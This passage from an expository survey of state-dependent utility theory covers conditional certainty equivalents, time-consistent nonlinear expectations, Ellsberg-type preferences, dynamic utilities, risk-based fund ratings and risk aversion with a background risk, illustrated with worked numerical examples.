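A conditional certainty equivalent may not exist if utility has jumps. For example, the person from earlier gains an extra unit of utility if a payment covers her heating bill s. Suppose an act pays exactly s if a coin lands heads and s - 0.1 if it lands tails, and she will learn the bill but not the coin toss. Her average utility is then s + 0.45. A sure payment gives her less than s if it is below the bill and at least s + 1 if it covers the bill, so this act has no conditional certainty equivalent. Her preferences satisfy the sure-thing principle but are not pointwise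 continuous.

### Time-consistent nonlinear expectations

If u(s, x) = x, the formula gives the ordinary conditional expectation of f. Other utilities give nonlinear versions of it. Berton and colleagues define these versions directly, without mentioning preferences. Fix a probability P with at least three disjoint events of positive probability. For every G, let 𝓔_G be a rule that turns each bounded payoff X into a payoff that depends only on G, and let 𝓔₀ be the rule for no information. The family is time-consistent if

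- for every event A in G, replacing X with 0 off A replaces 𝓔_G(X) with 0 off A and leaves it unchanged on A, and
- 𝓔₀(𝓔_G(X)) = 𝓔₀(X), so valuing X in two stages gives the same result as valuing it at once.

Suppose 𝓔₀ is also strictly monotonic and continuous for bounded sequences of payoffs that converge in almost every state. Then every such family has the form 𝓔_G(X) = u_G⁻¹(E[u(s, X(s)) | G]) for some continuous, strictly increasing and jointly measurable state-dependent utility u with finite averages. Conversely, every such utility produces such a family.

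The proof ranks acts by 𝓔₀. The two conditions make 𝓔_G(X) a conditional certainty equivalent of X, so the ranking satisfies the sure-thing principle, and the continuity theorem provides a measure and a utility. That measure may differ from P, but it has the same null events, so one can multiply the utility by the measure's density with respect to P and use P instead.

In 2009, Michael Kupper and Walter Schachermayer characterised the time-consistent families for which only the distribution of the payoff matters. The utility is then the same in every state. *Adapted Law Invariance and Time-Consistent Dynamic Risk Measures* (2026) explains why with a two-period proof. If only distributions matter, time consistency lets one replace any lottery inside a larger lottery with its certainty equivalent. A classical theorem of Kolmogorov, Nagumo and de Finetti then shows that the certainty equivalent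 has the form u⁻¹(p₁u(x₁) + … + pₙu(xₙ)), apart from extreme cases such as valuing a lottery by its worst outcome. For financial risk measures, one usually also requires that adding a sure amount to a payoff adds the same amount to its value. This leaves only linear and exponential utilities, as in Wakker and Zank's theorem on constant risk aversion.

The householder does not fit this framework if she thinks all severities equally likely. The acts s and 1 − s then have the same distribution, but she values the first at 595 dollars and the second at 491.

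In the 1990s, Shige Peng introduced another family of nonlinear expectations, called g-expectations, which are found by solving a stochastic differential equation backwards from the final payoff. All information must come from a Brownian motion, a continuous random path, whereas Berton and colleagues allow any state space. But g-expectations have to be consistent only for the information available at successive moments, not for every possible G, and some of them violate the sure-thing principle.

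### Is the principle too strong?

Berton and colleagues suggest that their equivalence may show the sure-thing principle to be too strong, since people violate it in choices like those Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The second pair of bets is the first pair with the same prize added for yellow, so the principle rules out this reversal.

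Suppose a cautious woman thinks there may be anywhere from 10 to 50 black balls, and values a bet by its lowest expected payment. For a prize of 100 dollars, her values are:

| Winning colours | Her value (dollars) |
| --- | --- |
| Red | 33 |
| Black | 11 |
| Red or yellow | 44 |
| Black or yellow | 67 |

If she will learn whether the ball is yellow, some bets have no conditional certainty equivalent. The bet on red is worth as much to her as a bet that pays 75 dollars if the ball is red or black. But if both bets also pay 100 dollars for yellow, the first is worth 44 dollars and the second 78. If she will learn whether the ball is red, every bet has one. She knows how many balls are red, so she can replace any payments for black and yellow with a single amount that does not depend on the payment for red.

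Whether the theorem counts for or against the principle therefore depends on what the person might learn. Someone who wants a definite value for every act, whatever information arrives, must satisfy the principle, but a much weaker condition is enough for someone who knows in advance what kind of information to expect. The second case is common in finance, where prices and other news arrive in a known order, so requiring equivalents for every G is more than many applications need.

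### Utilities that change over time

In the formula for g, the utility of a payment before the news is the average of its utilities afterwards, so a sure payment is worth the same at both dates. *Stochastic Dynamic Utilities and Intertemporal Preferences* (Maggis and Maran, 2018; journal version 2021) drops this restriction. At each of a series of dates, a person compares an act g that pays now with an act f that pays at the next date. She may prefer g after some news and f after other news. The axioms require that she can compare the two acts on some event that matters, that her comparisons on different events are consistent with each other, and that she satisfies conditional versions of strict monotonicity, the sure-thing principle and pointwise continuity.

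Maggis and Maran take her initial utility as given and assume three disjoint non-null events at every later date. Their theorem is that the axioms hold exactly when there are a probability P and a utility uᵢ for each date i, depending on what she knows by then, such that g is at least as good as f whenever

uᵢ(g) ≥ E[uᵢ₊₁(f) | information at date i]

outside a null event, and only then. The same holds with both comparisons reversed. If a positive sum has more utility now than its average utility at the next date, she will accept less money in order to have it now.

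As with Wakker and Zank's integral, one can replace P with any other probability that has the same null events and adjust the utilities to match, so one cannot separate discounting from belief by observing her choices.

In their example, a man can have a million euros now or his grandmother's villa on Lake Como in two years. In between, there is a 1 percent chance that Italy will leave the European Union and default. The villa would then be worth only 200,000 euros, and he would get half as much utility from each euro he gained. Maggis and Maran calculate that the villa's expected utility at the intermediate date equals that of the cash, but they weight the no-default case by 0.9 instead of 0.99. With the correct weight, the villa is better by about 10 percent. Their conclusion that he should wait before deciding still holds, because after a default he could take the cash, with a utility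 of 500,000 instead of the villa's 100,000. A 1 percent chance of this gain adds 4,000 to his expected utility.

The theorem uses a special notion of continuity under which, for every bounded act f, the utility at each date is continuous at the amount f(s) in almost every state s. Berton and colleagues say that their own theorem removes this complication, since one can choose utilities that are continuous everywhere.

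### Rating bonds and funds

Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rating Criteria, Risk Measures, and Risk Consistency*, apply Wakker and Zank's integral to financial ratings. The loss X on an investment is a share of the amount invested, with gains counted as negative losses, and its risk is

ρ(X) = ∫ v_s(X(s)) dP(s),

where each v_s is an increasing function with v_s(0) = 0. A rating agency sorts investments into a few categories according to ρ(X).

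Ratings determine ρ up to a positive factor, even though each rating shows only which side of a cut-off the total falls on. Because the total is a sum over events, one can compare two losses on a small event by adding the same losses on other events until the cut-off lies between the two totals.

The main theorem for this class connects the shape of v_s to diversification. A mixture of two investments never gets a worse rating than the worse of the two if and only if one can choose every v_s to be convex, so that each further loss in a state hurts at least as much as the one before. These functions may differ from state to state. But if the ratings must also agree with every comparison on which all risk-averse people with ordinary expected utility agree, v_s must be the same convex function in every state. An intermediate condition, for a fixed list of economic scenarios, allows the function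 to differ between scenarios but not within one.

Guo and colleagues also consider the condition that a pool of similar assets should not get a worse rating as it grows. This condition again requires convex functions within scenarios, but it allows an extra penalty for losing everything, because a pool loses everything only if all its assets do, which becomes no more likely as the pool grows. If ρ is continuous and depends only on the distribution of losses within each scenario, the conditions on diversification, risk aversion and pooling are all equivalent.

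Guo and colleagues test the idea on four American index funds from 2016 to 2025. The rating firm Morningstar uses a formula equivalent to averaging (1 − X)⁻² − 1, where X is the loss, so a 10 percent loss adds 0.235 and a 10 percent gain subtracts 0.174. Guo and colleagues average this separately over months when the economy was weak, normal or strong, and weight the averages 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. QQQ, a fund that tracks the technology-heavy Nasdaq-100, most often ranks first under both methods. From late 2022 to early 2025, QQQ fell sharply in Morningstar's ranking, at times to last place, but its rank under the new measure was more stable. Guo and colleagues think this may be because their measure gives less weight to losses in a strong economy.

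Since the three kinds of month were about equally common, the weights make a loss in a weak economy count 2.5 times as much as the same loss in a strong one. But Guo and colleagues chose these weights themselves, and the same weights would also suit an investor who minds a given loss equally in any economy but expects more weak months than in the past.

### Two risks at once

The householder and the policyholder care only about money. *Risk aversion with two risks for state-dependent utilities* considers a person who faces both a risk X to wealth and a background risk Y, such as future health, and whose utility is U(x, y, s). She is risk-averse to X in the presence of Y if she prefers having the expected value of X for certain, with Y unchanged, to facing both risks.

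The first main theorem covers cases where the state that affects her tastes is independent of both risks. It gives the condition under which she is risk-averse in this sense for every non-trivial probability and every pair of risks of a given kind:

| Relation between X and Y | Condition on utility in every state |
| --- | --- |
| Independent | Concave in wealth |
| Expected wealth never falls as Y rises | Concave in wealth, with extra wealth worth no more when y is higher |
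| Any relation | A concave function of wealth plus a function of y |

These conditions are no longer enough when the same state determines both the risks and her tastes. In one example, two states are equally likely, and utility is ln x + y in the first and 2 ln x + y in the second. An act that pays 6 in the first state and 10 in the second is better than a certain 8, even though utility is concave in both states, because the larger payment comes where money is worth more. For this setting, the paper shows that it is sufficient for utility to be concave in wealth and for the covariance between X and the marginal utility of wealth, measured at the expected value of X, to be zero or negative. In the example this covariance is 0.125, so the condition fails.

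The policyholder's choice of 12 in health and 9 in illness also fails the covariance test because, at its expected value of 11.25, an extra unit of money is worth 1 to her in health but only 0.89 in illness.

Requiring risk aversion for every non-trivial probability in this setting rules out most state dependence. Suppose that the background risk does not affect utility at the lowest level of wealth, as when someone has nothing left to spend on her health. Under the conditions in the table, she is risk-averse for all these probabilities only if her utility is the same in every state, up to an additive constant that may differ between states. These constants don't matter because they add the same amount to both sides of every comparison. Guo and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for ratings, where agreement with all ordinary risk-averse investors also requires a single function for all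 states.

The distinction between the two settings matters for insurance. Suppose the owner of a building may lose both the building and the profits from it, but can insure only the building, at a fair price. Full insurance is best for her if the two losses tend to occur together, her utility is concave in money in every state, and the state affecting her tastes is independent of the losses. This independence fails for a policyholder whose illness both causes her medical bills and changes what money is worth to her, and she buys 4 units of cover instead of 7.
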